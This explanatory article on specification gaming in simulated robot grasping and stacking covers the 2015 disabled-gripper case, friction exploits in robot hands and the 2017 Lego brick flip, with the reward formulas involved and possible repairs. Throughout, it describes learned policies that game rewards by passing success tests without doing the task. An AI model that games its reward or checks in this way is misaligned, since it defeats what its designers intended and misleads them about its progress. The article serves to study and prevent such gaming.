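# Documented cases of specification gaming in simulated robotic grasping and stacking

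## How a simulated robot arm is rewarded, and how a reward can be gamed

Researchers often train robot arms in simulation before trying the same skill on a real machine. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earned more. The designer has to express the task as a calculation that gives a high reward when, for example, the gripper holds the block or one brick sits on another. Sometimes the arm earns a high reward without doing the task. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, defined this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Researchers often call it reward hacking. In a well-known case from 2017, an arm flipped a Lego brick over instead of lifting it. Researchers disagree about whether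 such cases are just bugs or evidence about capable agents.

### The training loop

*Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course on reinforcement learning describes a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state of the world, and outputs an action. The environment changes, and a reward function returns a number. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

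In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. The observation included the angles and speeds of six arm joints and three fingers, and the positions and orientations of both bricks. The action set nine joint velocities. Each step lasted 50 milliseconds and each attempt, or episode, lasted 150 steps, so the arm had 7.5 seconds to finish.

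Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now is multiplied by about 0.37. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, averaged over many episodes. Because the return is a sum over steps, a modest reward collected at every step can add more to it than a large reward collected briefly at the end.

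MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind many of these tasks, computes how bodies move and touch in small increments of time. According to *Simulation*, a chapter of its documentation, MuJoCo stores the positions and velocities of everything in the scene, calculates contacts and forces, and makes all of these available to custom computations. A reward function is one such computation, so it can read a brick's exact height at every step, even if the policy sees only camera images. On a real table, somebody would have to install cameras or markers to measure that height, a difficulty that Popov and colleagues acknowledged for their own bricks.

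SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for another simulator, shows how short the code can be. Its reward for lifting a cube takes the cube's vertical coordinate from the simulator, subtracts the height at which the cube rests, and divides by 2 centimetres. The result is 0 while the cube lies on the table and 1 once it has risen by 2 centimetres. The measurement is perfectly accurate, but it covers only one point on the object, the reference point. The designer has to choose that point and decide what its position implies about the rest of the scene.

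### Three rewards for one pick-up task

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a task that is now a common benchmark. A simulated Fetch arm with a two-fingered gripper must grasp a block and move it to a target point on the table or in the air above it. The documentation of the current version, Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, gives two reward functions. Here, p is the block's position, g is the goal's position, and ‖p − g‖ is the straight-line distance between them.

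The default is a sparse reward, which changes only when the attempt passes a success test:

r = 0 if ‖p − g‖ is less than 5 cm; otherwise r = −1

The test inside this formula is the success criterion, the computation that decides whether the task counts as done. An episode lasts 50 steps by default. If the block never arrives, the rewards add up to −50 before discounting; if it arrives around step 30 and stays, they add up to about −30. The formula stays close to what the designer wants, but it provides almost nothing to learn from early in training. As OpenAI explained when it released the Fetch tasks, nearly all early attempts fail and earn the same constant reward, which contains no learning signal. OpenAI's remedy was hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the object ended up.

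A shaping reward attacks the same problem by paying for partial progress. The simplest one for this task is minus the distance to the goal:

r = −‖p − g‖

A block 30 centimetres from the goal now earns −0.3 per step and a block 10 centimetres away earns −0.1, so any movement of the block toward the goal raises the reward. The documentation calls this reward dense and uses it in place of the sparse one. The dense reward still gives no guidance until the arm touches the block, because the block does not move before then. Designers therefore often add a term that rewards moving the gripper toward the object. SAPIEN's tutorial uses 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance in metres from gripper to cube. This term is nearly 0 at 30 centimetres, about 0.24 at 10 centimetres and about 0.80 at 2 centimetres.

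These shaping rewards carry a risk, because the policy that collects the most of them may not be the policy that does the task. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game that rewarded hitting green blocks along the course. The boat learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Shaping avoids this problem if it is potential-based, meaning that the designer gives every state a score and rewards only the discounted change in score from one step to the next. Over an episode, those rewards cancel except for the scores of the first and last states, so looping earns nothing extra. A fixed reward given at every step for being near something lacks that protection.

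Shaping can also favour one way of doing a task over another. Plappert and colleagues found that, with hindsight experience replay, sparse rewards generally worked better than dense ones, partly, they suggested, because a dense reward biases the policy towards a particular strategy. A robot hand that has to rotate an object may do best to secure its grip first, but a reward for closeness to the target pose encourages it to start turning the object at once. Without hindsight replay, they found dense rewards typically easier to learn from, which is why designers keep using them.

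A composite reward splits the task into parts and pays increasing amounts as the arm completes them. robosuite, a library of simulated manipulation tasks, has one for lifting a cube off a table, which is the first half of the Fetch job:

r = reach + grasp + lift

The reach term rises from 0 to 1 as the gripper nears the cube. The grasp term is 0.25 when the arm holds the cube and 0 otherwise, and the lift term is 1 when the cube is lifted and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 2.25 per step before rescaling. The sparse version of the task gives 2.25 for a lifted cube and 0 otherwise. Over a default episode of 1,000 steps, a gripper that only hovers at the cube can score close to 1,000, while one that lifts the cube by step 100 and keeps it up scores about 2,000. Lifting therefore scores higher, as intended, provided that the tests for grasping and lifting are accurate.

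Popov and colleagues measured what this kind of reward buys. They compared four reward functions on the full Lego task, with ten training runs for each condition:

| Reward for the Lego task | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| Sparse: 1 for stacked bricks | No progress |
| Grasp 0.25, stack 1 | Grasping, very slowly |
| Reach 0.125, grasp 0.25, stack 1 | Grasping sooner, but nothing beyond it |
| All of these, plus terms that rise smoothly with closeness | The full task |

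The reward that worked had five components, each with its own formula and assumption about what a position in the simulator means. The team could also avoid the extra formulas by starting episodes at points along an already successful stacking motion. The sparse reward was then enough, and every run learned the task within a million steps.

### Where the fault can sit

A gap between specification and intent can open in three places, and the later sections sort each case by them.

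The most obvious place for a flaw is the reward term or success criterion itself. The simulator behaves as expected and the code runs as written, but the formula gives a high value to a state the designer didn't anticipate. The circling boat is one example, as is any test that measures one coordinate of an object and assumes the rest are correct.

The fault can also be in the simulated scene and its physics. The reward formula may describe the task fairly well for the world the designer imagined, but the simulation can differ from that world. For example, a part that should stay fixed can move, or two bodies can interact in a way that real ones would not. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Authors disagree about whether to count such behaviour as gaming. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists simulator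 bugs separately from reward hacking, and suggests checking whether a hand-scripted policy can reproduce the impossible motion. Krakovna and colleagues count exploiting these bugs as gaming because the designer has made a false assumption about the environment, and designers of real-world systems make such assumptions too. The wider usage suits robot arms better because the reward is calculated from the scene, so an error in the scene becomes an error in what the reward measures.

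The remaining source of reward is a judge that looks at images. This can be a person who compares video clips or a visual reward model, which is a learned model that scores an attempt from camera images and an instruction. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that robotics researchers increasingly use such models in place of hand-designed rewards. One model in its experiments, Robometer, receives eight frames from an attempt and returns a probability of success. With an image-based judge, the designer doesn't have to write reward formulas, but the judge doesn't receive the exact positions available in simulation. Different outcomes that look similar in the frames therefore earn similar rewards. Luo and colleagues could detect these differences only because they labelled every attempt using joint and contact data that the reward model never received.

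The right repair also depends on where the fault is. Changing the reward formula will not fix an error in the simulated scene, and correcting the scene will not help if the judge cannot see the relevant part of it.

### Why training finds the gap

A learner can game a reward without any notion of cheating, as the method of Popov and colleagues shows. Alongside the policy, they trained a second network, the critic. It estimates the return that will follow a given action in a given state. In each update, the program adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next state and moves the critic's estimate towards that total. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the critic's estimate. Random noise on the actions keeps producing variations to learn from.

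Suppose one of those variations is a clumsy movement that happens to pass the success criterion. The critic's estimate for that movement goes up, and the policy shifts towards it. The next episodes contain more movements like it, which also earn reward. The same arithmetic would reinforce a genuine grasp, because neither update contains a quantity that represents what the designer meant. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of AI models that write software, also notes that training reinforces behaviour that violates the intent of a reward just as it would reinforce a real solution.

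Random exploration is also often more likely to find the exploit than the intended behaviour. Popov and colleagues judged it very unlikely that random exploration would produce a grasp followed by a stack. A behaviour that needs less precision will tend to occur sooner, and training can strengthen it before the intended behaviour has occurred once. After that, most of the exploration consists of random variations on the exploit.

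The reward curve rises whether the arm is learning the task or gaming the reward, so the curve alone doesn't reveal gaming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore advises engineers to log a measure of the real task separately from the training reward. In practice, researchers have often discovered gaming by watching the robot.

### What counts as a documented case

A case counts as documented here if a traceable source names the task, describes what the robot did, and makes clear what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from welcome inventions to useless tricks, and concede that no objective test separates them. Moving a block in an odd way is an exploit if the designer wanted the robot to grasp it, but a discovery if the designer only cared where the block went.

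Even this modest standard excludes many cases. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Finds A Way* that researchers seldom write up such behaviour formally and mostly share it as cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes. Their collection has 26 accounts from across machine learning, 16 of them new and told first-hand by the scientists involved. They took the rest from interviews and publications, sometimes asking the people involved for details. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020. Such collections are useful for finding cases, but a retelling can add or drop details, so the original report is better evidence where it survives.

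Many of the original reports consist of a single sentence or video. Popov and colleagues mentioned the flipped brick in one clause of a list of failures and showed an example in a video, but did not report how often it happened. By contrast, Luo and colleagues tested their trained policies on 128 fixed random seeds for each arrangement of a stacking task and published the rate of each outcome. A one-line report can establish that a behaviour occurred, and sometimes why, but not how common it was or whether a repair removed it.

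## 2015: an arm forces its disabled gripper open

Ecarlat, Cully, Maestre and Doncieux (2015), in *Learning a high diversity of object manipulations through an evolutionary-based babbling*, had a simulated robot arm explore what it could do with a small box on a table. In one experiment, the team disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close on command. The arm still picked up the box, by hitting it in a way that forced the fingers apart and lodged the box between them.

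### What the arm did

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) retold the case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms. Cully, Maestre and Doncieux co-wrote the collection, so the retelling is close to first-hand. In this account, the aim was to gather a wide variety of controllers that would move the box to as many places on the table as possible. A controller is the program that drives the arm, like a policy in reinforcement learning. With a working gripper, the search found controllers that grasped the box and some that launched it into a basket in front of the robot.

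The team disabled the gripper in a follow-up experiment. Lehman and colleagues report that the team expected the arm could then only push the box around clumsily. They don't state the experiment's purpose, but presumably the team wanted to see how much variety would remain without grasping.

Snapshots in the retelling show one successful attempt. The arm starts with its gripper closed and pushes the box towards its own base. It then moves the gripper closer to the base and sweeps it fast across the table. The collision forces the fingers open and leaves the box between them. From there the arm could carry the box to a broad range of positions, almost as if the gripper still worked.

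### A search that collects different outcomes

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm copies its best solutions, changes the copies at random and keeps those that score highest on a fitness function, which is the evolutionary name for a reward function. MAP-Elites, the algorithm in this experiment, keeps a whole grid of solutions instead. It works like this:

1. The designer chooses the features of behaviour that matter and divides their range into cells. The designer also chooses a score for comparing solutions within a cell.
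2. The program generates some random controllers, runs each one in the simulator and places it in the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. It picks a stored controller, copies it and mutates the copy, which means changing some of its parameters at random.
4. It runs the copy and finds the matching cell. If the cell is empty, the copy goes in. If the cell already holds a controller, the program keeps whichever of the two has the higher score.
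5. It repeats the third and fourth steps many times.

Cully and other colleagues used the same algorithm to find gaits for a six-legged robot. Their grid had six dimensions, each recording the fraction of time that one leg's foot touched the ground. They scored gaits by speed, so each cell held the fastest gait found for one pattern of leg use.

The relevant feature is the box's final position. Suppose the grid divides the table into 100 squares, and a closed gripper can push the box to 20 of them. The first controller to get the box to another square enters the grid however poor its score, because that cell is empty. If a controller gets hold of the box, its descendants can fill many of the remaining squares, because small mutations to the last part of its movement carry the box to different places. The opening push in the snapshots fits this pattern. A controller that only moved the box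 towards the base could already have filled a cell, and later mutations could have added the sweep.

This procedure does not depend on a definition of grasping, so it had no test for a successful grasp that could be wrong, and the boxes really did reach the new positions. A companion study by Maestre, Cully and colleagues (2015), *Bootstrapping interactions with objects from raw sensorimotor data*, took a similar approach, with a simulated PR2 robot searching for new effects on objects without a set task. A later project, *Automatically Generating Grasps with QD*, also uses a MAP-Elites grid, but it gives an attempt a fitness above zero only if the grasp succeeds, and it stores successful grasps in a separate archive. If its test for a successful grasp were wrong, that archive could fill up with false grasps.

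### What kept the fingers shut

The mistaken assumption was that a gripper without commands stays shut. In a simulator, a joint that receives no commands will still move if something pushes on it hard enough.

Lehman and colleagues don't explain how the team disabled the gripper in the simulator. The finger joints can't have been completely rigid, because the blow opened them, and they probably weren't limp, because limp fingers could hardly have held the box firmly. The behaviour fits joints that can move but that some force returns to the closed position. A simulated motor with limited strength that keeps holding its last target angle would do this. The blow would briefly overpower the motor, which would then press the fingers back against the box.

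If that inference is right, the team could have enforced the handicap by joining the fingers and palm into a single rigid body, or by having the program read the finger angles from the simulator at every step and discard any controller that changed them. The retelling includes no mention of a repair, and an exploratory study may not have needed one.

### Gaming, ingenuity or a contact fault

Lehman and colleagues put the case in a category they call unintended debugging, where evolution exposes and exploits unknown faults in software or hardware. They count one result from the six-legged robot in a different category, as a valid solution that went beyond expectations. Cully's team had assumed that the grid cell for walking with all six feet off the ground the whole time would stay empty, but the search found a way for the robot to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows.

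In both experiments, MAP-Elites reached outcomes that the researchers thought impossible, and the recorded results were accurate. But the experiments had different purposes. The walking project needed gaits that would still work after leg damage, so walking on elbows was a bonus. The gripper follow-up was supposed to exclude grasping, and the search undid that restriction.

Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on whether the specification includes the simulated scene. The written objective was to produce varied box positions, and the search did so, which means the arm gamed nothing if the specification is the objective alone. The ban on grasping existed only in the scene, as a property of the gripper. Under the wider usage of Krakovna and colleagues, which includes the scene, the arm satisfied everything the team had written down but still defeated the purpose of the experiment.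 The wider reading seems better here, because the team was relying on the scene to rule out grasping.

The trick also looks like tool use, with the box as a wedge to open the arm's own hand. It fits Lehman and colleagues' definition of creativity, which requires something to be both original and effective. The definition doesn't require foresight, which MAP-Elites lacks.

The remaining possibility is that the grasp worked only because the simulator miscalculated the collision. A simulator advances in time steps, so fast-moving bodies can overlap before it detects contact. A fingertip moving at 2 metres per second, for example, covers a centimetre in a 5-millisecond step. The simulator then has to push the overlapping bodies apart, sometimes with a force that no real collision would produce. The arm's fast sweep across the table makes this error more likely.

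Several checks would help to tell sound mechanics from a contact fault:

- Rerun the stored controller with a much shorter time step. A real mechanical effect should survive, while an artefact of coarse collisions will often disappear.
- Record how deeply the fingers and the box overlap during the blow, and how much force the simulator applies to separate them.
- Vary the box's weight and friction slightly, to see whether the trick depends on one exact collision.
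- Try the movement on a real arm whose gripper has the same restriction.

The last check matters most to anyone who wants to use the behaviour. A manipulation found in simulation may turn out differently on a real robot, so Kim, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *From exploration to control*, combined the search for new behaviours with local adaptation and tested the method on a Baxter robot. Even a successful hardware test would not settle whether a behaviour is gaming, since a trick can be physically sound and still defeat the purpose of an experiment.

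The same collection includes an older example of this. In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to steer a simulated arm, OSCAR-6, to a target point in the air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long as before. When they watched the arm, they found that a bug had disabled its main motor, but the arm was still turning by ordinary physics. It moved its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

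The gripper case has lost detail in retelling. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the public list that accompanies the essay by Krakovna and colleagues, describes it in one sentence about an arm with a "purposely disabled gripper" that found a way to force the gripper open. The sentence leaves out the search for variety, so a reader could easily assume that the arm was rewarded for grasping. The list credits Lehman and colleagues and links to the 2015 paper and a video. Neither retelling gives the number of controllers that used the trick or the number of runs in which it appeared.

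### Friction that real fingers don't have

Contact has long been a weak point of simulation. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes virtual creatures from 1994 that exploited a bug in collision detection to gain free energy by clapping parts of their bodies together. In a case from 2013, soft-bodied creatures sank into the floor between time steps and drew energy from the force that pushed them back out.

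For a hand that grasps, friction matters at least as much as collisions. In the standard model, a surface can resist sliding with a force of up to μN, where N is the force pressing the surfaces together and μ is the coefficient of friction. Two fingers that pinch an object of weight W from the sides can hold it up only if

2μN ≥ W

An object of 200 grams weighs about 2 newtons. To hold it, each finger has to press with about 1 newton if the friction coefficient μ is 1, and about 2.5 newtons if μ is 0.4. A policy that learned to press with 1.5 newtons when μ was 1 will drop the object when μ is 0.4, and nothing during training would have shown that the pinch was too weak.

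*Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), a paper from ByteDance's Seed research group, describes this problem in current work on robot hands. In the usual training task, an object sits on a table and the hand starts in a random pose above it. The hand has to approach, turn and close its fingers. According to the paper, policies trained this way frequently exploit physics that exists only in the simulator, typically unrealistic friction, which the authors call reward hacking. The results include precarious two-finger pinches and reliance on particular contact points, and the authors report that such grasps often fail catastrophically on real hardware. They don't give the exact reward used or say how often these grasps occurred, so this is testimony from practitioners rather than a measured case.

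The team responded by turning the task upside down. The simulated hand, a five-fingered model with 12 powered joints, stays fixed with its palm up, and the policy has to catch and steady objects that fall into it. Gravity brings the object to the hand, so there is no approach phase in which the policy could find odd ways of nudging the object or pinching it against the table. The team also varied the objects' mass, size, shape and friction during training, so a grip that depends on one high value of the friction coefficient fails in many episodes and no longer earns a high reward.

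The reward changed as well. A command between 0 and 1 tells the hand how firmly to grip, and multiplying it by the maximum force gives a target force, F_target. Each of the four fingers earns

r = exp(−(F − F_target)² / 2σ²)

where F is the force at the fingertip and σ sets how much error the reward tolerates. The value is 1 when the force is exactly on target and falls towards 0 as the error grows. A finger earns this only while it touches the object and its force is within the permitted range. The thumb gets a simpler reward, all or nothing, for staying within its range. A second set of terms does the same for the torque, or turning force, in the joints. Further penalties discourage jerky movement and fingers that bend by different amounts.

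The paper credits catching with suppressing the unnatural grasps and producing ones that wrap round the object. That may be true, but the reward could account for much of the effect. The terms add up over the fingers that touch the object, so a two-finger pinch forgoes whatever the other fingers could have earned. The penalty for uneven bending discourages a pinch too. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train one hand on the table and another by catching, with the same reward, and count the bad grasps. The paper's grasping experiments compare reward terms with one another instead:

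| Reward terms in use | Range of contact force | Joint torque (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Force and torque | 44.50–93.92 | 1.09–1.52 |
| Force only | 37.29–70.02 | 0.69–0.75 |
| Torque only | 38.45–47.12 | 0.85–1.02 |

The contact forces have no stated unit, but the last row is still interesting. The joints worked harder with only the torque terms than with only the force terms, yet the fingertip forces fell in a much narrower and mostly lower range. The authors suggest that the policy learned to tense its joints without passing the effort on to the object. That would also be a small case of specification gaming, this time caused by a flawed reward term, because the torque term measured effort in the joints when the designers wanted a firm grip. Rewarding fingertip force as well fixed the problem.

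The force terms still rely on simulated contact. The simulator estimates the force on each of a fingertip's 120 virtual sensors by multiplying a stiffness by how far the sensor has sunk into the object. This is a rough model of rubber, and a policy could in principle learn to exploit it. The authors reduce the risk by checking simulated contact forces and positions against readings from the real hand, which agree closely in the examples shown.

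They also ran the trained policies on the real hand without further training. It gripped irregular objects that were not in the simulation, and its grip tightened roughly in proportion to the command. This is evidence that the whole training method transfers to hardware, though the paper reports no success rate for these grasps. The paper gives detailed hardware figures for a second skill, turning a cube in the hand by 90 degrees at a time. Over ten trials, the best policy averaged 25.1 consecutive turns before failing, with a range of 8 to 55.

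In the cube task, a reward for reducing the rotation error could teach the hand to hold the cube still, because any attempt to turn it risked a penalty for letting it drift out of position. The researchers added a large bonus for completing each turn, after which the target moved another 90 degrees, so holding still no longer earned the highest reward.

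## 2017: a Lego brick is flipped instead of lifted

Popov and colleagues wanted a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. During reward design, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it, because the grasping reward measured the height of the wrong point on the brick. They mentioned this in one sentence, along with two other failures. They went on to train a policy that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. The flipped brick is now a standard example of specification gaming.

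### The task and its reward

The simulated arm closely copied a Kinova Jaco robot arm in the team's laboratory. The team hoped to show that a general learning method could learn a skill like this with an amount of practice that would be feasible on real robots. They trained the arm on the full task and on two parts of it, lifting the brick from the table and stacking a brick already in the gripper.

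The published reward for the full task relies on three tests:

- **Reach:** the pinch point, roughly where the fingertips would meet, lies inside an imaginary box around the brick.
- **Grasp:** the brick is more than 3 centimetres above the table.
- **Stack:** the centre of the brick lies inside a box around its proper place on top of the other brick. The program measures this relative to the lower brick, which can also move.

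Two further quantities rise smoothly from 0 to 1 as the arm makes progress:

a = 1 − tanh²(w₁d₁)

s = 1 − tanh²(w₂d₂)

Here d₁ is the distance from the pinch point to the brick, d₂ is the distance from the brick to its place on the other brick, and the constants w₁ and w₂ set how quickly the values fall off with distance. At each step, the arm receives the reward for the most advanced stage it has reached:

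| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Bricks stacked | 1 |
| Brick above 3 cm but not stacked | 0.25 + 0.25s |
| Pinch point at the brick, brick not lifted | 0.125 |
| None of these | 0.125a |

The grasp test uses the brick's height and no information about the fingers. Popov and colleagues justified inferring a grasp this way by noting that such a height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". An earlier version of that inference failed when the brick was flipped instead of lifted.

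### How a flip passes for a lift

Popov and colleagues did not print the faulty formula, but the geometry is easy to reconstruct with assumed numbers. Take a brick of height h on a table, and a reference point on its vertical axis at a distance c above the bottom face. While the brick is upright, the point is at height c. When the brick is upside down, the same point is at height h − c. Turning the brick over therefore changes the measured height by

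(h − c) − c = h − 2c

If the reference point is on the bottom face, c is 0 and the flip raises it by the full height of the brick. If the point is at the centre, c is h/2 and the flip changes nothing. A grasp test with threshold T will reject the resting brick but accept the flipped one whenever

c ≤ T < h − c

A half-turn exploits the test only if c is less than h/2, that is, if the reference point is in the lower half of the brick.

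Suppose the brick is 4 centimetres tall and the designer wants 3 centimetres of air beneath it before paying for a grasp. The threshold is then 3 centimetres for the bottom face and 5 centimetres for the centre, which starts 2 centimetres up. Ignoring the studs, the two tests give these results:

| Position of the brick | Height of bottom face | Above 3 cm? | Height of centre | Above 5 cm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
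| Upright on the table | 0 cm | No | 2 cm | No |
| Upside down on the table | 4 cm | Yes | 2 cm | No |
| Held upright, 3.5 cm clear of the table | 3.5 cm | Yes | 5.5 cm | Yes |
| Upright on top of the other brick | 4 cm | Yes | 6 cm | Yes |
| Upside down on top of the other brick | 8 cm | Yes | 6 cm | Yes |

The bottom face is at the same height when the brick is upside down on the table as when it is correctly stacked, so no threshold on that height could separate the two. The brick's orientation would have separated them easily, and the policy received it in its observations, but the grasping reward did not use it.

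Flipping is also easier than grasping. A push in the right place can tip a brick over, whereas a grasp requires the fingers to line up on both sides, close and rise together. Once completed, either behaviour earns a grasping reward of 0.25 per step, so the flip can earn more in total because it takes less time. In a 150-step episode, an arm that flips the brick by step 20 collects 32.5 over the remaining 130 steps, while one that takes until step 60 to grasp it properly collects 22.5.

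*Specification Gaming Examples* lists an earlier case of the same mistake, from a 2008 simulation with no robot arm. Krcah evolved virtual creatures to jump and scored them by the height of the body block that was originally closest to the ground. The creatures grew a long vertical pole and flipped over. As with the Lego brick, the designer treated the height of a low point on the body as evidence that the whole body had left the ground.

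### Tests that a flip would fail

Popov and colleagues did not describe how they fixed the problem. In the published formulas, the reaching and stacking tests use a point roughly at the brick's centre, while the grasp test uses "height of brick 1 above table" without specifying a point. Presumably they moved the reference point for grasping to the centre as well.

That would stop a half-turn from earning the reward, but measuring from the centre can still fail with long objects. When a 12-centimetre brick stands on end, its centre is 6 centimetres up, so it would pass the 5-centimetre test without leaving the table. The cube in SAPIEN's tutorial is safer. Its centre starts 2 centimetres above the table, and the episode ends with a bonus of 100 once the centre is more than 4 centimetres up. Even when the cube is balanced on one corner, its centre is only about 3.5 centimetres up, so it can't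 pass in any resting position on a bare table.

For a box of any shape, the designer can calculate the height of the lowest corner. If the sides are l, w and h and the centre is at height z, then

lowest corner = z − ½(l·|u₁| + w·|u₂| + h·|u₃|)

Each u is 1 or −1 if its side of the brick is vertical, 0 if the side is horizontal, and in between if it is tilted. When the brick is upright or upside down, the formula reduces to z − h/2, which is 0 on the table. The result is 0 whenever the box touches the table, so flipping the brick, tipping it or standing it on end earns no reward.

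A brick lying loosely on top of the other one would still pass a test of its lowest corner's height, because all its corners are in the air. Rewarding a hold also requires information about the fingers. *Motion Planner Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation in Obstructed Environments* (2020) describes a task in which a simulated Sawyer arm has to lift an object out of a box. The program detects a grasp when both fingers touch the object, and gives a reward of 0.35 for each step this lasts. Progress in height without finger contact adds at most 0.15, so flipping the object would be a poor substitute for gripping it. However, the arm would also receive the 0.35 if both fingers touched the object without gripping it firmly. A safer grasp test would require finger contact and a raised lowest corner.

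Krakovna and colleagues suggested a fuller specification for the finished stack, in which the top face of the red brick is above its bottom face and the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue brick. They noted that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions.

Height thresholds are still in use. *FOCUS* (October 2026) gives the reward for a cube-lifting task, in which the lifting term has one of the largest weights and a minimum height of 4 centimetres. The terms for moving the cube to its goal have the same minimum. If height is measured at the cube's centre, flipping the cube cannot exploit this test, but a designer who reused the code for a long or flat object would have to check the geometry again.

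### A bad grip, and a brick that never comes down

Popov and colleagues also reported that the rewards for reaching and grasping could lead to "a grasp unsuitable for stacking". They didn't describe the grasp, but many bad ones would have earned the reward. An arm that holds the brick at a steep angle, or with a finger underneath it, passes a height test as easily as one that holds it level. To stack the brick, the arm has to keep the underside clear and line it up with the studs below.

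In principle, the larger reward for stacking should correct this, since only a good grip leads to it. But the correction can't begin until the arm has stacked the bricks at least occasionally, and before that, every grip that keeps the brick in the air earns the same reward. This may help explain why the arm never progressed beyond grasping when the only rewards were fixed amounts for reaching, grasping and stacking, although the team did not make that connection.

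In the remaining failure, the arm held the brick but did not stack it. Popov and colleagues explained that the arm would stop receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. They did not say what caused this gap, but a height threshold could. In the example with 4-centimetre bricks, suppose the designer sets the threshold for the brick's centre at 7 centimetres to ensure a generous lift. A correctly stacked brick has its centre at 6 centimetres, so the arm would have to lower the brick through the last centimetre without the grasping reward, and the stacking reward would start only when the brick was in place.

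The published reward values show how much this costs. Suppose the arm is holding the brick above its target at step 60, with 90 steps left. Suppose also that lowering it takes 10 unpaid steps, and ignore discounting and the small reward for reaching:

- Holding the brick until the end earns 90 × 0.25 = 22.5.
- Stacking it successfully earns 80 × 1 = 80.
- Dropping it during the attempt earns nothing more.

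An arm that could stack reliably would get a much higher return by stacking than by holding on to the brick. Even with a gap of 60 steps, it would get 30, compared with 22.5 for holding on. But an untrained arm will usually drop the brick or miss. If p is the probability of success, trying to stack is worthwhile only when 80p is greater than 22.5, so p must exceed about 28%. Early in training p is close to zero, so each attempt lowers the return and the policy shifts towards holding on.

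The smooth term for approaching the other brick helps the arm find the right place, but it also increases the reward for waiting there. A brick held very close to its target can receive almost 0.5 per step, or 45 over the remaining 90 steps, which raises the required success rate to about 56%. The arm learned the full task from the usual start only with the smooth terms, so their help with finding the target presumably outweighed the extra reward for hovering.

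Alex Irpan's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) reserves the term reward hacking for a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer intended. Irpan argued that training far more often gets stuck in a poor local optimum, a behaviour that earns more than similar behaviours but much less than the best one. The arm that never stacks is stuck in such an optimum, since it would earn more by stacking.

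Whether the flip fits Irpan's narrow definition depends on which reward is counted. It fits if only the grasping reward counts, because a flip can earn more than a real grasp. On the full task, the flip earns much less than stacking. An arm that grasps the brick by step 60 and stacks it by step 80 collects about 75 from those two stages, compared with 32.5 for the early flip. The flip meets the broader definition of specification gaming either way, because it satisfies the test for a grasp without producing one. By contrast, the arm that holds the brick in the air has grasped it and only failed to finish the task.

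The gap would matter less if the designers had used potential-based shaping, which rewards only changes in progress. Holding the brick still would then yield no reward, or a slightly negative one with discounting, so the arm would have no steady reward to lose. The published function instead gives a reward for every step spent at a stage. This at least makes hovering detectable from the total reward, because an arm that never stacks can get at most 0.5 per step, or 75 over a 150-step episode, while the team's successful policies averaged more than 100.

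### What the retellings changed

Popov and colleagues attributed the flip to "a grasping reward calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". They did not name the point or the threshold. Later writers filled in the missing details, and their accounts differ:

| Account | What the reward measured |
|---|---|
| Popov and colleagues, 2017 | A grasp, using the wrong reference point |
| Irpan, 2018 | How high the brick was, taken from its bottom face |
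| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | The height of the bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick |
| *Specification Gaming Examples* | Whether the bottom face was above a certain height |

The accounts agree that the team used the bottom face, and the geometry supports this, since a half-turn raises only points in the lower half of the brick. But the accounts are not independent, because the entry in the public list credits Irpan as its source. The entry also links to the original video, which shows the behaviour at 27 seconds. Irpan did not explain how he knew which face the team had used.

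The more important disagreement is whether the reward increased with the height of the brick's bottom face or was a fixed amount above a threshold. When the essay by Krakovna and colleagues appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why, if a higher bottom face earned more reward, the arm didn't put the brick upside down on top of the other one. With 4-centimetre bricks, that would raise the bottom face to 8 centimetres instead of 4.

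Krakovna replied that the reward for grasping was a fixed amount, given if the brick's bottom face was more than 3 centimetres up. Placing the brick upside down on the other one would have been harder and earned no more than flipping it on the table. Krakovna acknowledged that the essay made the reward seem proportional to height and planned to correct it, but the version on DeepMind's website still has the original wording.

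The reply fits the published formula, which also rewards height above a threshold. It better explains why the arm flipped the brick, since every way of passing a threshold gets the same reward, including the easiest. If the reward were proportional to height, the arm could always get more by holding the brick higher, and a flip would get only a small part of the available reward.

The condition that the arm must not be touching the brick is harder to reconcile with the original, because a grasping reward that stopped whenever the gripper touched the brick would never reward a grasp. Such a condition would suit a test for a finished stack, where the designer wants the arm to let go, but neither the published stacking test nor Krakovna's reply includes it. It may come from an unpublished version of the reward, but the original authors' description of a grasping reward is more reliable.

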